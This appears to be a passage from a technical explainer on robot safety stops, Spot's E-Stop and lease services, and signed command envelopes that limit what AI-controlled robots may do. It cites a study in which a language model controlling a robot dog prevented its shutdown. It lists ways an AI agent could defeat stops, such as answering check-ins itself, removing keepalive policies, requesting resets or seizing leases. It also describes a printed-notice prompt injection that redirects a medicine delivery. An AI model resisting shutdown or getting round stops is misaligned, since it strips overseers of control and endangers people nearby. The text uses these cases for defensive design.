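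The technical content is therefore similar, but legal scrutiny comes at different times. In the EU, the hospital robot's manufacturer has to show that the robot meets the safety requirements before selling it. In the United States, the duty to protect workers doesn't cover patients, so much of the legal pressure on the manufacturer would come from the prospect of a lawsuit after an injury. The gap may be smaller in practice because, as KEBA's specialists note, many companies outside Europe follow the European requirements so that they can sell their robots there.

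## Emergency stops and what counts as a safe stop

The hospital robot stops many times on a single delivery. It stops when it reaches room 101, when a patient steps in front of it in the corridor, and occasionally when a nurse hits the red button on its side. These stops differ in who or what can trigger them, what they override, and what it takes to get the robot moving again.

### Normal, protective and emergency stops

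| | Normal stop | Protective stop | Emergency stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what triggers it | The AI model, the command layer or an operator | The safety controller | A person, by hand |
| What it overrides | The current movement | All commands from the AI model and the motion controller | Everything except other protective functions, such as freeing a trapped person |
| How it ends | With the next command | When the area is clear, plus a manual reset if the risk assessment calls for one | With a manual reset, then a separate start |

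The main standard for emergency stops is ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015). It requires that a single human action trigger the stop and that the function work at all times, in every operating mode. It also requires that people be able to press the button without first considering what the stop will do, so the designer has to work out the consequences in advance. That is hard for a robot that might be carrying a box, leaning on someone or walking on two legs.

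Under ISO 13850, an emergency stop may supplement other safeguards but not replace them. People react too slowly for it to do so. Suppose a nurse needs 1.5 seconds to notice that a hospital robot is heading for a patient and to reach the button. If the robot is moving at 1 m/s, takes 0.1 seconds to respond and needs 0.25 m to brake, it travels 1.85 m before stopping. If its scanner had triggered a protective stop, it would have travelled 0.35 m.

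Manufacturers often make the emergency stop more reliable than the protective stop. For one robot arm, Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Function* lists 2.87 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour for the emergency stop (Performance Level e) and 3.92 × 10⁻⁷ for the protective stop (level d), about 14 times as many. On a busy ward, most stops would be protective stops.

Each button also has a "span of control", the set of machines it stops. ISO's default span is the whole machine, but a button can cover a section or a group if stopping everything would create new hazards. In the hospital, a button on the robot's body could stop only that robot, and a button on the corridor wall could also stop the linen cart. The wall button needs a clear label because people won't look up its span in a manual during an emergency.

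### Stop categories 0, 1 and 2

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops by what happens to the motors' power:

- Category 0 removes the power immediately.
- Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then removes the power.
- Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

Motor drives have a function for each stop category. Safe torque off gives a category 0 stop, "safe stop 1" (SS1) gives a category 1 stop and "safe stop 2" (SS2) gives a category 2 stop.

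ISO 13850 allows only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop, and the choice between them depends on the risk assessment. Doosan's arm follows this rule by using safe torque off or SS1 for its emergency stop, while its protective stop may also use SS2. Category 2 suits short waits, such as when the hospital robot holds a box above its tray while a patient walks past. The motors stay powered to hold the arm in position, so the robot can continue as soon as the patient has gone. Because the arm could still move, the safety controller has to monitor the standstill and cut the power if the arm drifts.

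Category 0 relies least on software, but it needs mechanical brakes. If the hospital robot had none and friction slowed it at 0.2 m/s², it would take 2.5 m to stop from full speed. Going down a 1-in-12 wheelchair ramp, it would speed up because the pull of gravity along the slope would be stronger than friction.

A Category 1 stop is gentler, but it depends on the drives to slow the robot correctly. Suppose the designer allows 0.7 seconds for braking, after which the safety controller cuts the power even if the robot is still moving. Normally the robot stops within 25 cm. If a faulty motion controller instead accelerates it at 1 m/s², the robot goes from 1 m/s to 1.7 m/s and covers 0.95 m before the power is cut, and its mechanical brakes then need another 0.72 m to stop it. A better design checks that the robot is slowing down. If it detects the fault and cuts the power after 0.1 seconds,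 the total stopping distance falls from 1.67 m to 0.41 m.

RobCo's *Safety Specifications (preliminary)* applies the same reasoning to a modular robot arm. When something triggers one of its safety functions, the arm makes a category 1 stop. When the safety system detects an internal error, the arm makes a category 0 stop, since a controlled stop might no longer work.

### Why releasing the button must not restart the robot

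An emergency stop button latches, staying down until somebody twists or pulls it out. Under ISO 13850, unlatching the button permits a restart but must not cause one, and no start command may take effect while the stop is active.

Suppose the robot has driven over a patient's drip line. A nurse presses the emergency stop button and kneels to free the tube from the wheel. A colleague who can't see the nurse finds the robot blocking the corridor and releases the button. If releasing it restarted the robot, the wheel would turn with the nurse's hand next to it.

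An AI model can make this worse because it may have kept sending commands during the stop, or the robot may still hold the unfinished part of a chunk of actions. The model planned those movements from an image taken before anyone knelt down in the corridor. The command layer should therefore discard everything it received before the reset and have the model plan again from a new image.

A full restart of the hospital robot could go like this:

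1. Someone finds out why the robot stopped and checks that nobody is within its reach. ISO requires the instructions to include an inspection before the reset.
2. That person unlatches the button.
3. They press a separate reset button, which the safety controller accepts only if all its safety functions are working.
4. Someone gives a new start command.

Schneider Electric's *Implementation of safety requirements from applicable standards* warns that designers may need to require a separate start command after an emergency stop reset to prevent an unintended restart.

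Protective stops have looser rules. *Manual reset function*, a forum post that quotes the relevant clause of a standard, says the stop must last until conditions are safe for restarting, and calls for a manual reset only if the risk assessment indicates one. If a patient crosses an open corridor and the scanner detects nobody there afterwards, the hospital robot can reasonably restart by itself. In a cramped room, the patient may have stepped into the scanner's blind spot, so a nurse should check the area before the robot restarts.

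A reset button can also jam. If the safety controller only checked whether the button was down, a button jammed in that position would cancel every later stop immediately. According to Schneider Electric, ISO 13849-1 ties the reset to the button's release, while the company's own function responds to the press. Both require the signal to change, so a stuck button cannot keep resetting the robot.

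### Boston Dynamics' software stop for Spot

Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, has a stop that works over a network. Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service* explains how to set it up:

1. **Configuration.** A program tells Spot how many "endpoints" to expect and how often each must check in. An endpoint is a device or program that can stop the robot, such as the operator's tablet.
2. **Registration.** Each endpoint claims one of the roles in the configuration.
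3. **Check-in.** Spot issues a number, called the challenge. The endpoint sends back the number's one's complement, in which every binary 0 becomes a 1 and every 1 becomes a 0, so the answer to 10110010 is 01001101. It also sends a stop level. Spot's reply contains the next challenge.
4. **Operation.** Spot allows power to the motors only while every endpoint is registered, has answered correctly within its timeout and has set its stop level to NONE.

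An endpoint has no challenge to answer at its first check-in, so Spot returns an error that the endpoint can ignore. After that, a wrong answer does not reset the timeout, so repeated wrong answers have the same effect as not answering.

There are three stop levels:

| Level | Effect on Spot |
|---|---|
| NONE | Allows motor power but does not switch it on |
| SETTLE_THEN_CUT | Spot tries to stop and sit down, then cuts motor power |
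| CUT | Spot cuts motor power immediately |

Spot's SETTLE_THEN_CUT resembles a category 1 stop, and its CUT resembles a category 0 stop. Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services* warns that cutting power abruptly makes the robot drop, and encourages developers to let it settle first where possible.

If the endpoints disagree, the most restrictive level applies, according to Boston Dynamics' message definitions (2022). As with operating limits, adding an endpoint can therefore only make the robot easier to stop. DroneDeploy, whose software can operate Spot, describes a configuration in which both its own agent and a second program must check in.

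The same definitions give each endpoint two timeouts. When the first runs out, Spot settles and then cuts the power. When the second runs out, typically 3 to 4 seconds later, Spot cuts the power whatever position it is in. Suppose the first timeout is 5 seconds and Spot is walking at 1 m/s when the tablet loses its connection, just after a check-in. Spot could walk another 5 m before it begins to stop.

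A shorter timeout reduces that distance but makes Spot sit down at every brief gap in Wi-Fi coverage. The owner has wide latitude in setting the timeout. Even the one special endpoint whose communications Spot's firmware verifies may have a timeout of up to 65,530 seconds, or about 18 hours. Boston Dynamics encourages developers to send short-lived commands and keep resending them, which would usually stop a remotely driven Spot much sooner if it loses contact. That does not help if the robot is following a long route on its own.

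### What the challenge proves

A correct answer shows that the link works in both directions and that something at the other end is responding. Because the number changes each time, an old all-clear is also harder to replay.

However, the response does not prove who sent it. Reversing the bits takes no secret key, so any program that can read the challenge can calculate the response. Boston Dynamics separately authenticates programs that connect to Spot, so the service isn't open to everyone on the network.

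A successful check-in also doesn't prove that a person is watching, because a program can answer challenges in the background while the operator is away. If the check-ins run separately from the AI model, they can continue after the model has frozen.

Up to version 3.2 of the software, Spot would not power its motors without this service. Since version 3.3, Spot can run with no endpoints. The newer system, described in Boston Dynamics' *Keepalive Service*, lets programs set policies for what Spot does after different periods without contact. In the company's example, Spot records an event after 10 seconds, starts walking back after 15, shuts off its motors after 25 and turns itself off after 60. Spot can also operate without a policy, and programs can remove policies at any time.

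A robot that loses its connection can walk back instead of stopping on the spot. This can restore the connection and saves someone from having to fetch the robot. But Boston Dynamics' *AutoReturn Service* warns that the robot may move autonomously for unexpected distances, which can be dangerous for anyone nearby. The company recommends a low limit on how far the robot may go and a short E-Stop timeout. These options make sense for a robot inspecting an empty substation at night, but on a hospital ward the owner should make at least one E-Stop endpoint mandatory again.

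Since version 3.3, Spot has reported a lost endpoint as a keepalive failure instead of an emergency stop, according to Boston Dynamics' *Spot Release Notes*. The new label is more accurate because a lost connection stops the robot without anyone pressing a button.

### Wired and wireless buttons

Spot also has hardware stops. Beilstein reported that Boston Dynamics had added a physical emergency stop button to the robot's back. A single active stop, in hardware or software, keeps the motors from powering on.

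A wired emergency stop button normally works by interrupting a current. Current flows through the button's closed contacts until someone presses it or a wire breaks, and either event stops the robot without waiting for a message or a timeout. Standard Bots' *Safety* describes a robot arm whose button triggers a category 1 stop, after which the brakes engage.

A certified wireless stop relies on regular messages, as Spot's software stop does. The handset typically sends several a second, each with an identity number, a counter and a checksum. If no valid message arrives within a fixed time, the receiver on the robot switches off two separate outputs. Certification mainly adds evidence. The developer must calculate a dangerous failure rate for everything between the button and those outputs, and an outside body checks the work. *E-Stop Service* gives no Performance Level for Spot's software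 stop.

With any stop that relies on messages, pressing the button can have no effect for up to the full timeout. The worst case is when the link fails just before the press. The table shows how far the hospital robot would travel in that case from 1 m/s, using plausible delays.

| Stop | Delay if the link has just failed | Distance until standstill |
|---|---|---|
| Wired button | 0.05 s | 0.30 m |
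| Certified wireless, 0.5 s timeout | 0.5 s | 0.75 m |
| Software stop, 5 s timeout | 5 s | 5.25 m |

The wired button is clearly the best of the three if someone can reach it, but a nurse at the other end of the corridor can't. The nurse could use a wireless handset from there, but a handset with a flat battery can look just like a working one, and the person holding it may release the stop without being able to see the robot. ISO 13850 has a separate clause on resetting stops from cableless stations. The hospital robot could reasonably have wired buttons on its body for anyone standing next to it and a wireless handset for whoever supervises the ward.

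### Keeping the stop out of the AI model's reach

Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* reports that a language model controlling a robot dog prevented its shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones.

A stop should therefore not pass through any software the AI model can change, or depend on the model following an instruction to allow it. This applies whatever the reason for the model's behaviour, since an unintentional bug in code the model wrote could also disable that software. The hospital robot's button should connect directly to the safety controller. The model can receive a message that someone has pressed the button, so that it can replan later, but it does not need a channel for replying.

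Developers working with Spot have to consider several ways an AI agent might interfere with its stops. An agent with wide software permissions might answer the check-ins itself or remove a Keepalive policy. Some Spots have a "Safety-Related Stopping Function" with a primary and a redundant stop, and Boston Dynamics' *Reset Safety Stop Command with the Python SDK* provides scripts that request a reset of either one. An agent might be able to send the same request, although ISO 13850 requires a deliberate human action to reset an emergency stop.

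Boston Dynamics blocks one of these routes, because its message definitions do not allow a new E-Stop configuration while the motors are on. To block the others, the developer could have the command layer pass on only movement commands, and could run the E-Stop endpoint on a separate device that the agent cannot log in to.

### When cutting the power is dangerous

A category 0 stop is safe only if the machine is harmless without power, which is roughly true of a conveyor belt or a bench saw but not always of a robot. ISO 13850 accounts for this by requiring that an emergency stop create no additional hazards.

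Suppose the hospital robot's arm is holding a 5 kg box a metre above a patient's legs. If the gripper needs power to stay closed, cutting all the power drops the box, which lands at 4.4 m/s with about 49 joules of energy. ISO 13850 notes that auxiliary equipment such as magnetic chucks and brakes may have to keep running during a stop. The arm can also sag by up to 5 cm if its brakes take 0.1 seconds to engage after the motors lose torque. A gripper that springs shut when it loses power would keep hold of the box, and a category 1 stop that engages the brakes before removing motor torque would prevent the sag.

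If the arm is pinning a patient against the bed with 140 N of force when the nurse presses the button, the brakes lock the arm in place and the patient stays under 140 N. A category 2 stop would be no better, because the motors would hold the same position. In the spring model used for the contact limits, 140 N compresses the chest by 5.6 mm, so backing the arm off by a centimetre would release the patient.

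ISO 13850 permits an emergency stop to include a reversal like this but does not specify how it should work. The retreat must be very short, because someone may be standing behind the arm. It also requires working motors and a sensor that correctly detects the contact, so staff also need a way to free the patient by hand, such as a brake-release lever or joints they can push back.

A robot can also be dangerous by standing in the wrong place. If the hospital robot stops in a doorway 1.1 m wide during a fire, the remaining 0.5 m is too narrow for a wheelchair or a bed. With the wheels locked and a friction coefficient of 0.6, dragging the 60 kg robot away takes about 350 N, which is a lot for one nurse. A brake release would help here too. The designer can also have the fire alarm make the robot drive clear of the doorway at low speed and then stop, instead of triggering an emergency stop.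 If someone presses the emergency button on the way, the robot still has to stop at once.

Because of these cases, the designer has to choose the stop category, the brakes and the gripper together. The cases don't justify removing the emergency stop or delaying it. Someone who presses the button usually has a good reason, and to judge that reason, a robot would need the kind of AI that the stop is supposed to override.

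### Robots that fall without power

The hardest case is a walking humanoid, because it stays upright only by constantly moving its joints. An 80 kg humanoid whose centre of mass is a metre above the floor would release about 780 joules in a fall. Under the spring model with the 280 N chest limit, the chest may absorb only about 1.6 joules, roughly 1/500 of that energy. Only part of the energy would go into any one person, but even 1% would exceed the 1.6-joule limit.

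Freezing the joints does not work either. In a simple model that treats the robot as a single mass on a light leg, a robot moving at speed v with its centre of mass at height h can come to rest only if it places a foot

d = v√(h/g)

ahead of its centre of mass, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 1 m/s and a height of 1 m, d is 0.32 m. The robot has to take another step in order to stop, and if a patient's foot is already there, it has to find somewhere else to step.

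In principle, a humanoid can make a category 1 stop by taking a last step and kneeling or sitting down before losing power. This takes longer than braking a wheeled robot, and it relies on the balance controller. If that controller is a neural network, as in Figure's humanoid, the designer cannot readily give the stop a Performance Level. The stop would also fail if the emergency was a broken knee motor.

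ISO is working on a standard, ISO 25785-1, for "dynamically stable" industrial mobile robots, meaning those that may fall over when they lose power. These include two-legged and four-legged robots and balancing robots on wheels. The standard uses this category because experts could not easily agree on what a humanoid is. ZDNet Korea reported on the standard in February 2026, based on a talk by Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3. The project was formally approved in May 2025 and involves more than 120 experts from 17 countries. They aim to publish around May 2028, which Franklin called fast for a standard.

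Defining the group by what happens without power is sensible because the hazard doesn't depend on whether the robot has a head or arms. But the standard is for industrial robots, so it may not cover a humanoid on a hospital ward. Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* and also found that safety standards lag behind the technology.

Meanwhile, manufacturers have come up with their own solutions, several of which appear in a 2026 Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint:

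- Neura Robotics says that its 80 kg humanoid tries to regain its balance after a fault and, if it can't, collapses onto itself like an imploding building.
- Dexmate puts its robot on wheels, with the battery and electronics in the base to keep the centre of mass low.
- Agility's humanoids work inside a Plexiglas cage at a car-parts factory.

Neura's approach would make the danger zone much smaller. A humanoid 1.7 m tall that topples like a pole can hit someone 1.7 m away, while one that folds up on the spot endangers mainly the people touching it. But the evidence for Neura's approach is the founder's description. A convincing test would cut the power at many points in the robot's stride and measure how far away its parts land.

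Wheels prevent most falls, but a wheeled robot can still tip forwards if its deceleration exceeds gb/h, where b is the horizontal distance from the centre of mass to the front wheels and h is the height of the centre of mass. With b = 0.25 m and h = 0.4 m, the limit is 6.1 m/s², well above the 2 m/s² at which the hospital robot brakes. Reaching forwards with a heavy box on a long arm could reduce b to 0.1 m and raise h to 0.7 m. The limit would then be 1.4 m/s², and an emergency stop at 2 m/s² could tip the robot over. The operating limits should therefore make the robot fold its arm before it drives fast.

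A cage is the most reliable solution, but it only works where people don't need to be near the robot. Makers of humanoid robots told the Wall Street Journal that they knew of no one seriously hurt or killed by a humanoid. That is weak evidence of safety, since humanoids are only beginning to enter workplaces.

Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* argues that humanoids should slow down, take another route or pause in proportion to the danger, instead of making a full emergency stop by default. This would make dangerous falls rarer, and a humanoid that slows down early also needs a shorter final step to come to a stop. The proposal doesn't settle what should happen when a person presses the emergency stop button.

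### Approved exit states

Sometimes a robot has to stop partway through a task even though nothing is physically wrong. For example, a pharmacist might cancel the delivery to room 101 because the box contains the wrong medicine. In *Physical AI Safety*, an article in the trade magazine Automation World, Gill-Lakhowal (2026) proposes that engineers define "approved exit states", so that the robot has a planned way to end each task when someone withdraws its authorisation.

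The argument starts from the fact that physical actions are not atomic. A database can cancel a half-finished transaction and return to its earlier state, but a robot that stops halfway through lifting a box is still holding it. Gill-Lakhowal also separates withdrawn authority from a fault or a hazard, because a safe movement can still be unauthorised. No one is in immediate danger when the pharmacist cancels the order, so the robot has time to finish tidily.

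For the hospital robot, a list of exits might look like this:

| Stage of the delivery | What the robot does if it loses authorisation |
|---|---|
| Driving along the corridor | Pulls over to the nearest clear stretch of wall and stops |
| Passing through a doorway | Drives clear of it, then stops |
| Holding the box above its tray | Lowers the box onto the tray and folds its arm |
| Handing the box to a patient | Keeps hold of the box and slowly draws it back |

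The last row shows why someone has to approve the exits in advance. Letting the patient take the box would give them the wrong medicine, even though it might seem the gentlest way to finish. But pulling the box out of a frail patient's hands could hurt them, so the robot should stop pulling once the force reaches a low limit and call a nurse.

Gill-Lakhowal points out that some exits may already exist. PackML, a set of standard machine states from the packaging industry, and ISA-88, a standard for batch production, both describe how equipment should leave a running state. Valves often have a "fail position" that they take when they lose power. Engineers still have to check that these exits cover every case. The check matters more with an AI model, which may combine steps in an order nobody listed, so the robot also needs a default exit for those cases.

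An exit is also a movement, so somebody has to authorise it. Without limits, a faulty or compromised AI model could continue its task by labelling it an exit. The hospital could cap each exit at, for example, 3 m, 0.3 m/s and 15 seconds. It should also store exits as fixed routines outside the AI model, because the model's behaviour may be the reason authorisation was withdrawn. The safety controller keeps monitoring for people throughout, and the emergency stop overrides the exit as it does everything else.

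Gill-Lakhowal recommends recording how quickly a withdrawal of permission reaches the motors, who approved the exit, and what authority the robot had at each moment. If the pharmacist's cancellation takes 2 seconds to get through the hospital's servers, a robot moving at 0.6 m/s drives another 1.2 m without permission.

Gill-Lakhowal suggests testing the exits by withdrawing authorisation at random points and checking the robot's behaviour against the approved plan. Random timing is good at finding situations the designers forgot, but it can miss short ones. If a delivery takes two minutes and the handover is critical for only two seconds, each random test has a 1 in 60 chance of hitting those two seconds. After 100 tests, there is a 19% chance that none has hit them, and it takes about 180 tests to bring that below 5%. Testers should therefore also withdraw authorisation deliberately during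 the handover, in the doorway and at the moment the gripper closes.

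## What a command to a robot must carry

A pharmacist can cancel the delivery to room 101 only if the robot can work out which delivery the cancellation refers to and whether the pharmacist is entitled to cancel it. An instruction such as "drive forward at 0.6 m/s" contains none of that information, so the command envelope has to supply it.

### A command envelope, field by field

Suppose the hospital robot has the medicine on its tray and the AI model commands it to drive down the corridor. The table shows a complete envelope for that command.

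| Field | Value in this example | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The ward's AI server | A visitor's phone could drive the robot |
| Person on whose behalf it is sent | The nurse who ordered mission 4417 | The AI model could start deliveries nobody asked for |
| Target robot | Serial number HR-07 | The linen cart could carry out the hospital robot's command |
| Action | Drive | Permission to drive could serve to move the arm |
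| Object | The box with barcode 88231 | The robot could bring another patient's medicine |
| Places | Nurses' station, east corridor, room 101 | The robot could take the right box to the wrong room |
| Numeric limits | At most 0.6 m/s | The robot could drive the right route too fast |
| Validity period | 14:05:00 to 14:05:05 | A delayed command could move the robot after the corridor had filled with people |
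| Freshness value | Command 58 of mission 4417 | Someone could record the command and send it again |
| Signature | Calculated by the AI server from all the fields above | Anyone on the network could change 101 to 103 |

The sender calculates the signature with a secret key. The robot checks it with a matching public key, which can verify signatures but not create them. The signature has to cover every field, because an attacker could change any omitted field without invalidating the signature. The sender and the robot also have to convert the fields to the same bytes. If one writes the speed as 0.6 and the other as 0.60, the robot will reject a genuine command.

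The validity period needs a precise definition. If it limits only when the robot may start, a 40 m drive that begins at 14:05:04 continues for more than a minute after the command expires. If it also limits the movement itself, the robot can drive at most 3 m on one command, and the server has to keep sending new ones. The stricter definition is safer for driving but unsuitable for an arm holding a box over a patient, because the arm needs a planned way to finish.

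The AI server signs whatever the model outputs, so a valid signature on a command to deliver to room 103 does not show that anyone wanted a delivery there. The nurse's order therefore needs its own signature, made with a key that the AI server does not have. The nurse cannot sign every command to the robot, however, because there are several a second.

One solution is two levels of permission. The nurse's tablet signs a mission that covers the whole delivery. It allows robot HR-07 to drive, pick up this box and hand it over, but only between the nurses' station and room 101, at up to 0.8 m/s, and until 14:30. Each command from the AI server refers to that mission, and the robot accepts the command only if the mission allows it.

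*AgentCap* (2026), a design for software agents, gives an exact rule for permissions that one party passes to another. The new permission must be for the same action and resource as the old one. It may not allow more uses or expire later, and the number of times it can still be passed on must go down. The strictest-limit rule applies again to speed, force and distance, so a command may tighten the mission's limits but not loosen them.

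### The robot's checks, in order

The command layer on the robot could handle the example like this:

1. Check the format. Every field must be present and every number must have a known unit. The software must not fill a gap with a guess.
2. Verify both signatures, the server's on the command and the nurse's on the mission. Until then, an attacker could have written any of the other fields.
3. Check the time and the freshness value. It is 14:05:02, nobody has cancelled mission 4417, and the robot has not yet acted on command 58.
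4. Compare the serial number with the one stored in the robot itself. A name that arrives over the network is not good enough, because an attacker could change it.
5. Compare the command with the mission. The mission allows driving, the box and the route match, and 0.6 m/s is below the mission's 0.8 m/s.
6. Check the robot's state. The robot is where the drive starts, and the box is on its tray.
7. Check for any further approval the action needs. An ordinary drive down a corridor needs none.
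8. Run a separate check of whether the movement is physically safe now.
9. Record the decision, then pass the command to the motion controller.

*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) uses nearly the same order in a design for robots directed by language models. A command has to pass every check, so the order doesn't affect which commands are accepted. Checking authority before safety just avoids analysing the physics of movements that nobody authorised.

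In their main example, the attack is a printed hospital notice that station 101 is closed and that the robot should deliver everything to station 103. The model accepts the notice as true and proposes the new route. On the hospital robot, a command to go to room 103 would pass the first four checks, because the ward's server really did send it, just now, to the right robot. It would fail the fifth because room 103 is not in the mission. If room 101 really is closed, the nurse can sign a new mission.

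These checks take time, but the robot doesn't have to repeat all of them. Chepuri and Srivastava suggest verifying the mission's signature once and keeping the result in protected memory, so that later commands need only the quick comparisons. *SINT Protocol* (2026), a similar design with signed permissions and physical limits, reports that 99% of its checks took no more than 5.1 milliseconds on a laptop processor. At 0.6 m/s, the hospital robot travels about 3 mm in that time. However, the records in that test were kept only in memory, so a robot that must save each record permanently before moving will probably be slower. The slowest 1% of checks could also take much longer.

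### Robots with simpler envelopes

Menlo's *Protocols* describes the programming interface of Asimov, a walking robot with 25 joints. Each command's envelope contains only a timestamp, a sequence number and either a walking speed, a series of joint positions or a change of mode. The walking speed can be up to 2 m/s forwards or backwards.

Asimov's envelope has no signature and no field that identifies the sender, the person behind the command or the robot. An application has to present a token when it connects, so security depends on who can join the connection and what that connection lets them send. This is fine for one developer with one robot. On a ward with several robots and programs, a robot that received a command on the wrong connection could not detect the error from the envelope.

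Menlo also warns developers that two of its mode numbers are swapped between commands and status reports. In a command, mode 0 means "stand" and mode 1 means "damp", in which motors typically only resist movement. In a status report, 0 means "damp" and 1 means "stand". A program that copied the number for "stand" from a report into a command could therefore make the robot sink to the floor. Using the same names and numbers everywhere would prevent this error. A signature would not catch it, because the program really did send that number.

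Factory fleets have a more detailed format called VDA 5050, a recommendation from the German car industry's association (VDA). Its latest version is *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026). An order contains the robot's serial number, an order number and a route made of points and segments, and each segment can have its own maximum speed. The robot rejects an order that is malformed, conflicts with one it is already carrying out or requires an action it cannot perform.

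VDA also has the robot reject an order if the robot is too far from the order's starting point. For example, an order to drive from the nurses' station might arrive while the hospital robot is still by the lifts. Every field in the order may be correct, but the robot would first have to drive to the nurses' station by a route that nobody had planned.

The fleet controller can release part of a route at a time. The robot drives to the last released point, even if the connection fails on the way, and waits there for more. This limits the robot's permission to move by place instead of time. If the hospital robot's server released the route only as far as the next doorway, the robot would wait there during a network failure instead of driving through. But the server can't take back a segment it has already released, and VDA warns that even cancelling the order is unreliable over a wireless network.

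VDA 5050 does not cover cybersecurity. The operator is responsible for securing the server that distributes the messages, so anyone who gets past that server's protection can send a valid order.

### Leases on Spot

Commands to Spot must show who currently controls the robot. Boston Dynamics' *Lease Service* explains that a program must hold a lease to command Spot, and that each part of the robot can have only one owner at a time. The "body" lease covers the entire robot, but a program can also lease just the arm, the gripper or the legs ("mobility").

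The owner of a lease can delegate control by creating a sub-lease. In Boston Dynamics' example, an application takes over from the operator's tablet and gives a sub-lease to Spot's navigation service, which gives another to the service that carries out commands. The lease contains the names of the programs that have held it, so a developer can trace the chain. If the tablet sends a command after the takeover, Spot rejects it because the tablet's lease is older.

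Before accepting a command, Spot checks that the lease is genuine and current, that it covers the parts of the robot required for this type of command, and that no newer lease exists. The lease's owner must also keep confirming that it is still there. If the owner stops doing so, the lease becomes "stale" and another program may acquire it.

Leases let a robot decide which command to follow when two authorized senders conflict. Suppose the AI server and a technician both have permission to drive the hospital robot, and at the same moment one sends a command to turn left and the other sends a command to turn right. Both commands are valid and correctly signed, so the robot can't use the signatures to choose between them.

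However, a lease contains no destination, object or speed limit. A program that holds the lease on Spot's arm may use it for anything the arm can do. Programs can also forcibly take a lease from its current holder. Boston Dynamics says that only a person who knows what they are taking control from should do this, but the lease does not show whether a person made the decision. An AI agent with access to that function might use it just to continue its task. The hospital robot would need both a lease to establish who is in control and a mission to specify what they may do.

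### HDP-P and irreversible actions

Helixar Labs' *HDP-P* (2026), a draft for physical AI, ties a person's permission to a particular robot. The person signs a token that lists the robot's hardware ID, the permitted actions, the forbidden zones, and the limits on force and speed. One example is a token for a factory arm that may pick and place parts with at most 50 N of force at 0.25 m/s, and may not pass its permission on to other robots.

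HDP-P also sorts actions by how hard they are to undo:

| Class | Meaning | Example | What the robot needs before it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fully reversible | Reading a sensor | An ordinary token |
| 1 | Reversible with effort | Picking up an object and placing it | A token for physical actions |
| 2 | Not practically reversible | Cutting material | Confirmation from the person who signed |
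| 3 | Irreversible and potentially harmful | A surgical incision | Explicit permission in the token and confirmation by two people |

If a confirmation doesn't arrive in time, the robot makes a safe stop. It must also write its log entry before it moves.

The classes reserve people's attention for the actions that matter most, but assigning them is difficult. HDP-P requires software to classify each action by the robot's real surroundings, so the same command can change class when somebody walks in. Helixar Labs gives the example of a fast arm movement that becomes class 2 because people are nearby. When the hospital robot places a box in a patient's hands, the action is mechanically class 1 because a nurse can take the box back, but if the patient swallows the wrong medicine, nobody can undo that. If the AI model chose the class, it could mistakenly lower its own need for approval, so fixed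 rules outside the model should assign it.

The token also contains a hash of the AI model's weights, which is a short fingerprint of the numbers that determine the model's behaviour. If someone replaces or retrains the model, the hash no longer matches and the robot rejects the token. This stops an untested model from using a tested model's permission, but it does not show that the tested model is safe. If the model runs on a server, the robot also has to trust the server's report of which weights it is using.

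Some details of the draft are inconsistent. Helixar Labs describes the tokens as time-limited, but its example token has an issue time and no expiry time. The *HDP-P* software package lists five checks, covering the token's validity, the ceiling on the class, the ban on class 3, the forbidden zones, and force and speed. The list omits the robot's hardware ID.

A bigger problem is that HDP-P builds on the first version of a protocol for recording who authorised an AI agent, and that protocol has since changed. Dalugoda (2026), in *Human Delegation Provenance Protocol (HDP)*, revised it in October. Its tokens are now only records, and no system may use one to decide whether to allow an action. Dalugoda also removed the checks for expiry and replay, because a reviewer objected that a token that can block actions is a second access control system, which gives attackers another way in and can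 cause failures that the main system wasn't designed to handle.

HDP-P uses the token in a way the new version forbids. That ban is sensible for software that already has good access control, but many robots have little or none, so they need something that can refuse a command. A developer can still use HDP-P's list of fields, but building a product on the token would be unwise until Helixar Labs resolves the conflict.

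### The Command Authority Envelope

*Consented and Attributable Agent Authority for Operational-Technology Control Actions* (Morrison and Whiteside, 2026) proposes an envelope for AI agents that control industrial equipment such as turbines and circuit breakers. It is an Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body behind many internet standards. The latest version, 02, is from 31 August 2026. The IETF has not endorsed it. The IETF lists the July version, which Morrison (2026) wrote alone, as an individual draft that belongs to none of its publication streams.

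The envelope has five parts, which Morrison and Whiteside call bindings. A command's risk class determines how many it needs. "Observe" covers readings, "Adjust" covers changes within pre-approved limits, and "State-change" covers anything that affects safety or reliability.

| Binding | What it establishes | Observe | Adjust | State-change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | Which software sent the command | Required | Required | Required |
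| Principal reference | Which person or organisation it acts for | Optional | Required | Required |
| Authorisation grant | That they allowed this action on this equipment, until a stated time | Optional | Required | Required |
| Binding moment | That a named person approved this exact action | Optional | Recommended | Required |
| Audit record | Who did what, under whose authority | Required | Required | Required |

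If a required binding is missing, invalid or impossible to check, the equipment must refuse the command. The rule does not apply to safety functions, which must never wait for an identity check. A plant must also be able to check the envelope without an internet connection, using stored keys.

On the hospital robot, reading the battery level would be an Observe action, and driving along the mission's route would be an Adjust action. Handing medicine to a patient would reasonably be a State-change, so a named person would have to approve each handover, which means 50 approvals on a day with 50 deliveries. A nurse who has approved thousands of correct handovers may stop looking closely, and *SINT Protocol* lists the burden on operators as an open problem. Each approval should at least cover the whole handover, because approving every short batch of arm movements could take the nurse as much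 work as delivering the medicine.

Version 02 adds a rule for cases where nobody knows whether an action happened. If the connection fails while the robot is handing over the medicine, for example, the system must record the outcome as unresolved. If it recorded the command as refused and tried again, the patient might get a second dose. A new attempt needs a new approval, and the system may not resolve the outcome by asking the AI agent what happened.

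Of these designs, this one has the most carefully reasoned account of who approved what, but it is far from a product. Morrison and Whiteside haven't specified how to encode the five bindings as one message, they report no interoperable implementations, and several documents that the envelope depends on are also individual drafts. The authorisation grant has to identify the equipment and the type of action, but it doesn't have to set a numeric limit. For a robot, permission to "drive" without a maximum speed is too broad, so a designer would have to add one.

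### AuthGuard-R: separate checks for authority and safety

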